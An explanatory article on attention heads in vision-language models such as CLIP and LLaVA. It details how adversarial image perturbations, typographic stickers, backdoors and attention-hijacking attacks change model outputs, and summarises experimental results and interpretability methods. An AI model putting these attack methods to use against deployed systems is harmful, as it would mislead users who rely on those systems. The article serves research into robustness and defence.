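# Attention heads and adversarial attacks on vision-language models

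## How a vision-language model processes an image, and what an adversarial attack is

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together. Some of these models score how well a caption fits a picture, and others answer questions about a picture in ordinary prose. They process pictures using attention heads, which are small units that run in parallel, many to a layer, and copy information from one part of the input to another. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the model's input or training data, intended to cause a wrong output or one the attacker has chosen. A common model has several hundred heads in its image-processing half alone. Whether each head gives an attacker a separate way to attack the model depends on what the head computes and where its output goes.

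### From a photograph to a caption score

Take a photograph of a dog, 336 pixels on each side. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), the model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced at OpenAI, turns the photograph into one vector, a long list of numbers. A second network turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between the image vector a and the text vector b:

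(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Radford and colleagues trained both networks on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion false pairings. The trained model can classify images without further training if the user writes a caption for each possible label ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the one most similar to the image. To make CLIP call a dog a cat, an attacker only has to change the image so that its vector moves away from the dog caption and towards the cat caption.

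CLIP models use one of two kinds of image encoder, and most work on their attention heads concerns the Vision Transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced. It cuts an image of height H and width W into HW/P² square patches of side P. With 14-pixel patches, the dog photograph becomes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The sum is a patch token. The encoder places one extra vector, the class token, before the patch tokens. The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image, but it gathers a summary of the whole image as it passes through the layers. One more linear map turns its final state into CLIP's image vector.

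Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a small feed-forward network. Each part computes an update and adds it to the token's existing vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and every update so far.

### What one head computes

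A head has its own three learned matrices. Multiplying the tokens' vectors by these matrices gives the queries Q, the keys K and the values V, with one row per token. The head then computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a single query or key. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one: scores of 2, 0 and 0 become a weight of 0.79 on the first token, with the remaining 0.21 split evenly between the other two. Each token then receives the weighted average of the value vectors.

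Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula has two parts that one can treat separately. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head draws on (its routing), and values determine what it copies from them (its content).

The large Vision Transformer has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide. For each token a head produces a result of 64 numbers. Textbook accounts lay the 16 results end to end, which gives 1,024 numbers again, and multiply them by one large output matrix O. Put like that, the heads seem to blend into each other. They don't. Cut O into 16 horizontal blocks, one per head, and the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices in blocks gives

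[r₁ r₂ … r₁₆] O = r₁O₁ + r₂O₂ + … + r₁₆O₁₆

Each term on the right is a head contribution, the vector that one head adds to the residual stream. The term r₁O₁ does not depend on what the other 15 heads in the layer computed for this input. A researcher can therefore set it to zero, or to its average over many images, without changing the other terms in that layer. This is called ablation, and it is the basic tool for finding out what depends on a head.

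Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, carry the sum through to CLIP's output. They write the contribution of one head to the class token as

α₀Wz₀ + α₁Wz₁ + … + α_N Wz_N

where zᵢ is the vector of token i as it enters the layer, αᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to token i, and W combines the head's value and output matrices. The last step in CLIP is linear too, so the image vector is itself a sum with one term for every head in every layer, plus terms for the feed-forward networks and for the class token's starting value. One can even ask how much a given patch added through a given head. Later work on CLIP, such as *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), starts from the same decomposition.

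The sum is exact within a layer but needs careful interpretation across the whole network, for two reasons. First, both derivations leave out layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its own spread and so lets one very large contribution shrink the effect of all the others. Second, each head's term counts only what that head adds directly to the output. A head in layer 5 also changes the stream from which layers 6 to 24 compute their queries, keys and values, and those indirect effects are counted in other heads' terms. The algebra does not establish whether different heads do different jobs.

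### From a photograph to a written answer

CLIP can rank captions but cannot write one. LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, gets written answers by joining CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model. The dog photograph goes through the encoder as before. A projector then maps the encoder's output vectors Z into the space that Vicuna uses for words:

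H = WZ

Every vector in H has the same length as a word vector, so the language model can process the picture as if it were several hundred extra words. In the first LLaVA, the projector W was a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5, the version in most of the attack literature, replaces this with a small two-layer network. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes this network and the next step, in which the model joins the projected image tokens and the user's text tokens into one sequence and the decoder writes its answer one token at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this chain of encoder, projector and language model as a minimal template for models of this kind. Other designs exist, such as Flamingo, which feeds image features into the language model through extra cross-attention layers.

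Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projector, using 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. They left CLIP's weights unchanged in both stages, which reduced the training work but also meant that LLaVA inherited any weaknesses CLIP already had. OpenAI has published CLIP's weights, so an attacker can study that part of LLaVA without using LLaVA itself.

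LLaVA also uses a different encoder output than CLIP does. CLIP's score depends on the class token, while LLaVA uses the grid features, which are the vectors at the patch positions. A head that writes strongly to the class token therefore directly affects CLIP's score, but it can affect LLaVA's answer only if the information also reaches the patch tokens. Results about heads in CLIP may not hold for LLaVA, even though the encoder is the same.

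The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has attention heads in both its image encoder and its language decoder. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the encoder has 24 layers with 384 heads in total, and the Vicuna decoder has another 32 layers of heads. Encoder heads process only the picture, and any token there can draw on any other. In the decoder, image and text tokens share one sequence, and each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The answer comes after both the picture and the question, so the decoder's heads are the first place where the two compete to influence what the model writes.

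### Perturbations and budgets

The best-studied attack adds a small pattern δ to an image x. In the notation of Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey of 88 works on attacks, vulnerabilities and defences, the attacker must keep

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget. The usual way of measuring δ is by its single largest entry. A budget of 8/255 then means that each colour value in the image, on the standard scale from 0 to 255, may move up or down by at most 8. That is hard for a person to see. But the dog photograph has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 colour values, and the attacker may choose the shift for every one of them.

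What the attacker optimises is usually the quantity that the developers used in training. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it as

L = − Σ log P(yₜ | earlier words, image, prompt)

with one term for each word yₜ of a given answer. L is small when the model finds that answer likely. In an untargeted attack the attacker takes the correct answer and looks for the δ that makes L as large as possible. In a targeted attack the attacker takes a sentence of their own and makes L as small as possible.

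The standard search method is projected gradient descent. Starting from the original image x₀, the attacker computes how L would change with each colour value, moves every value a small step α in the helpful direction, and cuts back any value that has strayed outside the budget. For an untargeted attack, one round is

x ← clip(x + α · sign(gradient of L), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

and a targeted attack has a minus sign in place of the plus. Attackers repeat this tens or hundreds of times, sometimes thousands. The gradient passes back through all the heads between the pixels and the answer, so the attacker need not know which of them matter, or whether any single one does. (Attacks that aim at attention itself put a different quantity in place of L.)

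Researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended effect. This rate is hard to interpret without the attack's budget and the definition of success. For example, it is much easier to make a model describe a dog incorrectly in any way than to make it output the specific word "ambulance".

### What the attacker controls

A white-box attacker has the victim model's weights and can run projected gradient descent on it directly. Few real attackers have this access, but the setting gives researchers an idea of the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the image using a model they have and then tries it on the victim. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dong and others in which Google's Bard misdescribed images optimised against surrogate vision encoders. The survey also describes an intermediate class, gray-box attacks, in which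 the attacker knows some component of the victim. Systems like LLaVA are vulnerable to these because their encoders are often public.

Typographic attacks need no gradients. The attacker adds written words to the picture, such as a sticker reading "cat" next to the dog, so that the model responds to the word instead of the animal. The change is visible, and a budget like 8/255 does not apply because black letters on a white sticker change some pixels by nearly the full range. Success rates for stickers and invisible noise are therefore not directly comparable.

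A training-time attacker controls some of the data that the model learns from, or a component that other developers will reuse, and uses it to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Once the backdoor is planted, the attacker only needs to put the trigger in an input to activate it.

### How vulnerable models are in 2026

Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate in detail, 58 involve images or video. More than half (36) assume a black-box attacker, who has no access to the victim model's internals, while 16 assume white-box access. The survey includes only peer-reviewed work, and its counts show which attacks researchers have studied, so they are poor evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

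Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, with its standard CLIP encoder, on 500 images from each of several datasets. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they scored the model's captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The score fell from 121.30 on clean images to 6.34 after 100 rounds of an automatically tuned version of projected gradient descent at a budget of 8/255. A stronger attack at the same budget, which tried several reference captions and then retried the images on which it had failed, lowered the score to 1.63. The stronger attack also reduced the model's average accuracy on question answering from 54.55% to zero.

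A captioner that scores 1.63 is useless, but the number of heads alone does not explain the failure. Malik and colleagues built the same system around an encoder of the same size and type, whose developers had trained it on adversarial images and captions at web scale. That system's COCO score was 80.96 at 8/255 and 53.14 under the stronger attack. Adding random noise to the image before the unmodified model processed it also recovered much of the lost performance, even when the attacker had optimised over noisy copies. The gain from noise does not extend to a fully white-box adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence as well as the weights.

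Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models newer than LLaVA-1.5 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision). They computed gradients through only the vision encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters, and moved the image's encoding as far as they could from the original. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, this untargeted attack succeeded on at least 93% of images for every model. An attack counted as successful if a small language model judged the new description different in meaning from the old one, which is a lenient test.

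The targeted version was much harder. Zini and colleagues paired each image with a random other image and tried to make the model describe the second when shown an altered copy of the first. At the same budget, they succeeded for 41% of pairs on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. A larger budget raised the rate for Qwen to 25% but left the rate for Phi unchanged. All four are small models with public weights, and these results and those of Malik and colleagues provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems, whose weights an outside attacker does not have.

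## What it means for attention heads to be separate pathways

The idea that each attention head gives an attacker a separate way into a vision-language model combines four claims, and a person could accept some but not others.

1. Heads do separable work. Different heads add different information, and changing one leaves most of the others' work intact.
2. An attacker who controls only the pixels can move a chosen head, by changing where it attends or what it copies.
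3. Moving a few heads is enough to change the model's output.
4. Different heads offer different routes, so a defender who closes one leaves others open.

Most of the evidence that heads do separable work comes from researchers who edited heads inside the model, whereas an attacker who supplies an image can change only the pixels. The pixels pass through every earlier layer before they affect a late head, and a pattern that changes that head's output may change many others too. If the fourth claim fails while the rest hold, the model has one weakness that shows up in several heads, and a single repair might remove it.

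An attack can also succeed when all four claims are false, because projected gradient descent doesn't need any particular head to matter.

### A test for head-specific vulnerability

A model has a head-specific vulnerability if neutralising particular heads weakens an attack, but neutralising equally many comparable heads does not. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of images. A researcher neutralises eight suspected heads by replacing their contributions with averages, then runs the same attacked images again, and the success rate falls to 25%. Neutralising any eight heads might have disrupted the attack's finely tuned pixel pattern, so the researcher repeats the test with many random sets of eight other heads from the same layers. If the attack still succeeds about 80% of the time in these tests, it depends on the suspected heads. A fall to 25% here too would mean that the attack was fragile,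 not that it depended on those heads in particular.

The researcher must also check performance on clean images. A model that can no longer name anything will not output "ambulance" when a targeted attacker wants it to, so the damage would look like a successful defence. In an untargeted attack, the damage would look like a successful attack, because a damaged model gives wrong answers even without one.

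This test shows whether one particular attack worked through the suspected heads, but not whether the attacker had an alternative. Finding that out requires optimising the attack again, against the model with those heads neutralised. If success returns to 80%, another route was available, though it may run through the whole network rather than a few other heads. Evidence for two separate routes requires two attacks and two sets of heads, where neutralising either set stops its own attack but not the other.

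The number of random sets used for comparison matters because their scores can vary widely. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), Kadir and Sonntag studied sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, selected for attending strongly to the part of an image that a question concerns. In one experiment, they showed the model a grid of four pictures and forced a set's attention onto one of them. The score was the probability of the correct answer with attention forced onto the right picture, minus its probability with attention forced onto a wrong one. Single random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets was reliably better than its random counterparts. Two other papers from 2026 had each used only one random set for comparison. When a selected set is ranked against R random sets, the smallest possible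 p-value is 1/(R + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 sets and 0.004 for 250.

Kadir and Sonntag got a much clearer result when they blocked the heads from the image altogether. For the two strongest sets, the probability of the correct answer fell by about 0.12, after they subtracted the effect of the same block on an irrelevant image. The average drop for 250 random sets was close to zero. Sets built to cause general damage, including whole layers and groups of 400 random heads, produced a drop of at most 0.025.

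So a model can need certain heads without those heads being especially good levers. A defender cares mostly about need, because blocking a head that the attack doesn't need achieves nothing. An attacker cares about leverage, and here random heads provided as much of it as selected ones. (Kadir and Sonntag used a very strong setting to force attention; in a small pilot at a weaker setting, several selected sets did appear to stand out.)

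### What each measurement can show

Researchers use five main methods to connect a head with a behaviour.

| Method | What the researcher does | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Records where the head attends | A correlation |
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier on the head's output | A correlation: the output contains the information |
| Ablation | Removes the head's contribution | A causal claim: the answer depends on the head |
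| Activation patching | Copies internal activity from one run of the model into another | A causal claim: this activity carries the difference between two inputs |
| Shapley value | Averages the effect of adding the head to many combinations of other heads | A causal claim, if the researcher actually switches heads off |

An attention map shows where a head attends, but not what it copies. A head can put 90% of its weight on a patch and copy almost nothing from it. It can also copy something that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and the map will look the same, because attention weights are never negative. *MM-SHAP* (2022) makes this point about input tokens, noting that attention can only show positive relevance, while Shapley values can be negative.

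Attention maps are still some guide to the kind of work a head does, but a poor guide to how much it matters. In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025), heads that mattered for visual tasks attended mainly to image tokens. But in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found no significant correlation in LLaVA-1.5-7B between a head's attention to the image and its contribution to naming the main object. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to the image and contributed little. Kadir and Sonntag also found that blocking the 100 heads with the most image attention had no measurable effect (−0.002). When they measured attention from different words of the prompt or answer, the list of "visual heads" changed, and a median of only 49 of the top 100 stayed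 the same.

*RECAP* (2026) describes linear probes that use the outputs of ten selected heads to predict whether a model's next 20 tokens will be correct. These probes scored at least 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while probes on ten random heads scored at most 0.55. The selected heads therefore hold information that the random ones mostly lack, though the model might never use it. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) also note in *V-SEAM* that probes are sensitive to their own design and can pick up spurious correlations.

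Ablating a contribution requires choosing a value to replace it. Zero is a simple choice, but the later layers may never have received it in training, in which case the resulting errors come partly from the unusual input. Kim and colleagues use an average for this reason. Wang and colleagues replace a head's output with the mean output of the other heads in its layer.

Activation patching uses two versions of an input. Wang and colleagues took questions such as "Is the object red?", used an image editor to change only the object's colour, and kept the cases in which the edit made the model's answer wrong. They then ran the model on the edited picture again, with the activity at one layer copied from the original, and measured how much the correct answer's score recovered. The same procedure would work with a clean photograph and its attacked copy, and would show at which layers the attack's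 effect is present.

A Shapley value gives each head its fair share of a joint result. If v(S) is the model's score with only the heads in S switched on, and n is the number of heads, the value of head h is

φ(h) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with h) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out h. This is the head's average effect when one switches heads on in a random order. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) applies it to heads in language models, where a positive value means that the head helps and a negative one that it hurts. The number of sets doubles with each extra head, so for several hundred heads one can only estimate the values. Kim and colleagues use a cheaper relative of this method: they switch off many different groups of heads and fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's score from which heads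 were on.

### A worked sum

Take a photograph of a cat next to a sticker with the word "goose" on it. CLIP has to choose between the captions "cat" and "goose". In this invented example, four heads matter, and positive numbers favour "cat". Three object heads add 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4. A text-reading head, which carries written words into the image summary, adds −3.0:

1.1 + 0.7 + 0.4 − 3.0 = −0.8

The total is negative, so the answer is "goose". Without the text-reading head it is

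1.1 + 0.7 + 0.4 = +2.2

and the answer is "cat". The object heads worked correctly all along, and their attention maps would show them attending to the cat.

The size of the effect depends on the intervention. If the text-reading head adds −0.5 on an average image, replacing its contribution with that average gives +1.7. Reversing its sign gives +5.2, because the head then pushes for "cat" as strongly as it previously pushed for "goose". Reversing a head's sign can therefore make it look more important than removing it would.

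If the sticker is removed and the text-reading head then adds nothing, removing the strongest object head leaves 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, and the answer is still "cat". Removing either of the other object heads doesn't change the answer either. A researcher who removed one head at a time and counted correct answers would conclude that none of the three has any effect. Shapley values avoid this mistake. When the heads are switched on in a random order, the first object head to come on produces the answer "cat". Each of the three comes first a third of the time, so each gets a value of one third.

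The sum leaves out layer normalisation. Dividing the image vector by its spread changes the gap between the two captions, though it can't make the −0.8 total positive. If the spread is 2 with the text-reading head and 1 without it, the totals become −0.4 and +2.2, so removing the head raises the total by 2.6 instead of 3.0. To account for this, Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and spread while the model processes an image and build them into the final projection. That makes the sum exact for the run they recorded, but a run without the head would have a different spread.

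The sum also leaves out effects that pass through later layers, and these can change the answer. Suppose the text-reading head sits one layer before the strongest object head. If removing the text-reading head lowers the object head's contribution from 1.1 to 0.3, the new total is 1.4 instead of 2.2. If another head in the later layer also starts to add −2.5, the total is −1.1 and the answer is "goose" again. Subtracting the text-reading head's term from the finished sum doesn't reveal these effects, so the researcher has to remove the head and run the later layers again.

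### Evidence from CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues first tested which parts of CLIP contribute directly to its image vector. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the feed-forward networks in the large model with averages, its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. Most of the direct contribution therefore comes from the 64 heads in those four layers, although earlier layers still supply their input.

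They then described each of the 64 heads in words. Head contributions in CLIP end up in the same space as captions, so one can compare the two directly. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts from 3,498 short descriptions generated with ChatGPT. For each head, it finds the description along which the head's output varies most from image to image, subtracts that component, and repeats. To check the result, they kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express and replaced everything else in the image vector with averages. The model still classified 72.77% of the photographs correctly.

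Some heads are highly specialised. For head 8 in layer 22 (counting from zero), the top five descriptions were all photos with a letter: V, F, D, T or X. Other heads had top descriptions that all concerned shapes, or numbers of objects. The top five for head 3 in layer 21, however, include a timekeeping mechanism, the Canadian lakes, Andorra and the Namib Desert, which don't suggest a clear role. Colours dominate the descriptions of at least four different heads. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head has a clear role, and suggest that some may have one only in combination with others.

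These descriptions are correlational, like attention maps, so the more important result is an ablation. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and CLIP tends to classify the birds by background. Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the heads whose descriptions concerned places and replaced their direct contributions with averages. On the group of images where the large model did worst, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads and reported the best of five tries, which reached 57.7%. A lucky choice of random heads could therefore account for about 10 of the 25 points, and the remaining 15 are better evidence that the place heads did something specific. For the largest model they tested, removing the place heads raised accuracy by only 6 points, while removing random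 heads did not raise it at all.

### Evidence from models that write answers

CLIP's heads are in an image encoder, but Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, looked for specialised heads in the language decoder of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a later version of LLaVA. They started with a list of words for a concept, such as colours. Each word has a direction in the space where the model chooses its next token. They reconstructed each head's output over many images using only those directions, and scored the head by the share of the variation this reproduced. They then multiplied the outputs of the highest-scoring heads by −1 to suppress the concept, or by 5 to strengthen it. As controls, they used ten random sets of other heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set.

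Reversing 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from the model's captions. In one caption, a dachshund in a pink sweater became a dachshund in a sweater. The same number of heads was enough to remove words about feelings or quantity, and the captions kept more than 80% of their original quality score. Multiplying 32 heads by 5 raised the number of concept words by more than 60%. *Head Pursuit* reports in its abstract that editing as few as 1% of heads is enough. A decoder of this size has 1,024 heads, so 16 is about 1.6%. The 1% figure better fits an experiment on a text-only model, where eight heads were enough to impair answers that named a country.

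Basile and colleagues also ran the two-way comparison needed to test for separate routes, though without an attacker. They selected 16 heads for each of six image-classification tasks, reversed their signs, and measured accuracy on every task relative to the unedited model. Reversing the heads for handwritten digits cut accuracy on digits to 28% of normal and left accuracy on satellite images at 90%. Reversing the heads for satellite images cut accuracy on those images to 64% and left digits at 100%. The two sets had no heads in common. Accuracy on traffic signs fell to between 40% and 72% of normal whichever other task's heads they reversed, including the heads for textures. Some tasks therefore rely on fairly separate heads, while others draw on many groups at once. All these figures come from reversing the heads' signs, which, as in the worked sum, is a harsher change than removing the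 heads.

Wang and colleagues used plain removal on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, with 12,647 mostly yes-or-no questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. They looked for positive heads, whose removal makes correct answers less likely, and negative heads, whose removal makes the correct answer more likely on questions that the model gets wrong. The positive heads differed across the three kinds of question. The negative heads overlapped much more. In LLaVA, the same three heads in the last three layers were negative for all three kinds.

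Removing ten positive heads lowered LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.72% to 82.34%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.57%. The effect is small but specific to the positive heads. The largest drop was on questions about relations, where InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 77.84%. Removing ten negative heads raised LLaVA's average to 88.51%. A gain of nearly four points from removing 1% of the heads is a little surprising, and part of it may come from choosing the heads on the same questions that measured the improvement. It isn't all an artefact, though, because average accuracy on the full set still rose by 2.7 points when Wang and colleagues rescaled heads they had chosen using a tenth of the data.

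A head's role can also depend on the question. Wang and colleagues list head 11 of LLaVA's first layer as positive for questions about objects and negative for questions about relations. A defender who removed the head to fix one kind of error could cause another.

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether heads' contributions stay separate after the later layers process them. They asked ten open models to name the main object in a photograph, then fitted a regression that treats the output score as a sum of contributions from each head. In every model, the regression explained more than 77% of the score's variation on average, which suggests that the contributions mostly add together, at least on this simple task. But no single head accounted for more than 5% of the score in 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so an attacker who wanted to change the model's answer by altering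 heads' outputs would usually have to alter several at once.

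## How an image can change what a chosen head does

To change what a particular head does, an attacker who supplies only an image must find pixels that alter the head's queries, keys or values. A routing attack changes where the head attends, while a content attack changes what it copies from the tokens it attends to. Most attacks do both to some degree, because a head computes its queries, keys and values from the same token vectors.

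### From one head back to the pixels

Suppose an attacker has the weights of the large Vision Transformer and wants one head in layer 12 to attend to the top-left corner of every picture. The attacker writes an objective J for that head alone, such as the average score that all the queries give to the corner's key. J depends on the pixels x only through X, the token vectors that enter layer 12, so the chain rule gives

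∂J/∂x = (∂J/∂X) · (∂X/∂x)

The first factor uses query and key matrices from the chosen head only. The second runs back through layers 1 to 11, including all their heads and feed-forward networks. The product has one entry for each colour value in the image, and the attacker can use it in projected gradient descent like the gradient of any other loss.

Targeting one head is therefore easy, but leaving the others unchanged is much harder, because the other 15 heads in layer 12 compute their queries, keys and values from the same X. A change to a token has no effect on another head only if all three of that head's matrices map the change to zero. Queries, keys and values have 64 numbers each, so one head can respond to 3 × 64 = 192 of a token's 1,024 dimensions. Six heads can respond to 1,152, which is more than the token has. Unless the heads' matrices overlap a great deal, every change to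 a token will affect at least some of the other 15. The attacker could add a penalty for affecting them and might keep their responses small, but the heads in layers 1 to 11 have also processed the altered picture, and every layer after the twelfth receives the result.

Routing and content also receive very different shares of the gradient. Write a head's output as AXW, where A holds the attention weights and W is the value matrix. A small change dX in the tokens changes the output by

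(dA)XW + A(dX)W

The first term is the change in routing and the second is the change in content. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, compared the sizes of the two terms in several Vision Transformer image classifiers. In most layers the routing term was typically about 20 times smaller. The gap narrowed towards the end of the network, and in the last layer the median ratio of routing to content ranged from 0.10 to 0.47 depending on the model.

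The softmax causes this imbalance. If a token has attention weight a, the slope of that weight with respect to the token's own score is a(1 − a). This is 0.19 when the weight is 0.25, but only about 0.02 when the weight is 0.98 and 0.01 when it is 0.01. Heads that have already settled on a few tokens give almost no gradient for changing their minds, even if a large enough push would redirect them. An attack that only tries to make the final answer wrong will therefore mostly change content. (Some attackers discard the routing term on purpose, to help their images transfer to other models.)

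### Redirecting attention

Lovisotto and colleagues got round the flat slopes by defining their objective on the scores before the softmax. Their attack, Attention-Fool, was one of several from around the same time that used an altered patch to mislead attention. The attacker replaces a small square of the image with a pattern of their own, and for one head the objective is

J = (1/n) Σⱼ (qⱼ · k*) / √d

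where k* is the key of the token at the altered square and the sum covers all n queries. Making J large draws every query towards that one token.

One key can attract nearly all of a head's queries, even though they come from different parts of the picture, because in trained models the queries often form one tight cluster and the keys form another, far away. All the queries therefore lie in roughly the same direction from the keys, so moving one key in that direction raises its score with all of them. In a simplified model of attention, Lovisotto and colleagues found that this takes a smaller perturbation when the query and key matrices have large weights, when there are more dimensions, and when the average of the token vectors is far from zero. Training seems to produce the large weights. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard classifier, the largest amplification by the combined query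 and key matrices was 0.80 at random initialisation and about 61 after training.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and white-box access to the models. The altered square covered one patch token, or 0.5% of the image, and its pixels could take any value, without a limit such as 8/255. ViT-B classified 85.0% of the clean images correctly. A strong standard attack, which used the same square but aimed only at a wrong answer, left 3.1% correct, and adding the attention objective reduced this to 0.1%. On a version of ViT-B that takes larger images, accuracy fell from 13.2% under the standard attack to 1.9% when the added objective targeted the class token's query. DeiT-B, a similar classifier with different training, was less affected. The standard attack left 16.8% correct, and adding an attention objective raised this to 19.3% when it targeted all queries but lowered it to 13.1% when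 it targeted only the class token's.

Routing made a very effective attack somewhat stronger on most models. It had a larger effect on one version of DETR, an object detector that runs a convolutional network followed by a transformer. The standard attack reduced that model's detection score from 54.41 on clean images to 31.76, while an objective that acted only on attention in the first transformer layer, ignoring the model's output, reduced it to 2.05. On another DETR model, attacked with a smaller altered square, the attention objective did no better than the standard one. None of these systems is a vision-language model, though CLIP's image encoder has the same kind of attention layers as ViT-B.

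Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked attention in encoders that vision-language models use. Their perturbation covers the whole image and stays within a set limit. For each head in the last layer, the objective multiplies the attention map on the clean image by the map on the altered one, entry by entry, then adds up the products over all the heads. Making this sum small pushes each token's attention towards places it previously ignored. A second attack moved the encoder's output embedding as far as possible from the original, and a third combined the two.

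The attention attack spoiled captions more than the embedding attack did. BLIP-2, a model that writes answers using a CLIP encoder, had a CIDEr score of 129 on clean COCO images, on the scale that Malik and colleagues used. At 8/255, its score fell to 8 under the attention attack and 19 under the embedding attack. The attention attack was also more effective against segmentation, the task of dividing an image into labelled regions. The embedding attack was more effective against classification. At 2/255, it succeeded on 97.9% of images against ViT-B/16, compared with 86.4% for the attention attack.

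Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Captions and region labels depend on how parts of the picture relate to each other, while classification needs only an overall summary. That is plausible, but some of the attention attack's disadvantage on classification may arise because its objective leaves out the class token's row and column of the attention map. CLIP's classification depends on that token. Silva and colleagues also found that the attacks transferred poorly between models. Images optimised on CLIP caused ALBEF, another image-text model, to miss the correct caption in only 2.6% of cases with the attention attack and 2.9% with the embedding attack.

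### What a captured head looks like

It is easy to miss a captured head in an attention map, because researchers often average the maps over all the heads in a layer. Take an encoder with 12 heads per layer and an image with only four tokens. If all four keys get equal scores from some query, each has a weight of 0.25. Suppose the attacker raises the first key's score by 5 in one head. Its weight in that head becomes

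e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4 = 0.98

The head now attends almost entirely to the attacker's token. But if the other 11 heads have not changed, the average weight over the layer is

(0.98 + 11 × 0.25) / 12 = 0.31

An averaged map would show a rise from 0.25 to 0.31. Raising the key's score by just 0.3 in all 12 heads would give the same average without capturing any head. To tell whether an attack captured one head or slightly shifted them all, a researcher has to look at each head's map separately.

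Even a correct attention map leaves out the value vectors. If the attacker's token has a value vector close to zero, the captured head copies almost nothing from it, but the head's output can still change a lot because it has stopped copying from the other tokens. If each of the other three tokens has a value of 4 in some direction, the head's output in that direction falls from 3 × 0.25 × 4 = 3 to about 0.08. This is nearly the same as ablating the head by setting its output to zero. If the head already gave 98% of its attention to a token with a near-zero value vector, raising that to 99% would barely change its output.

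### Routing and content compared

Several experiments compare the two kinds of attack on vision-language models. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed as a privacy tool, which the owner of a photograph could use to stop a model from detecting one object in it. The attack minimizes an objective with two parts, each summed over every head in the targeted layers. The routing part adds up the attention from all tokens to the patches in the chosen region, and the content part adds up the lengths of those patches' value vectors.

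They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models had correctly detected the object, then asked each model whether the object was in the altered version. The table gives the percentage of altered images in which each model still detected it.

| What Brachemi Meftah and colleagues reduced | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 7.0 | 28.6 | 14.1 |
| Values only | 58.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
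| Both | 1.7 | 10.5 | 6.1 |

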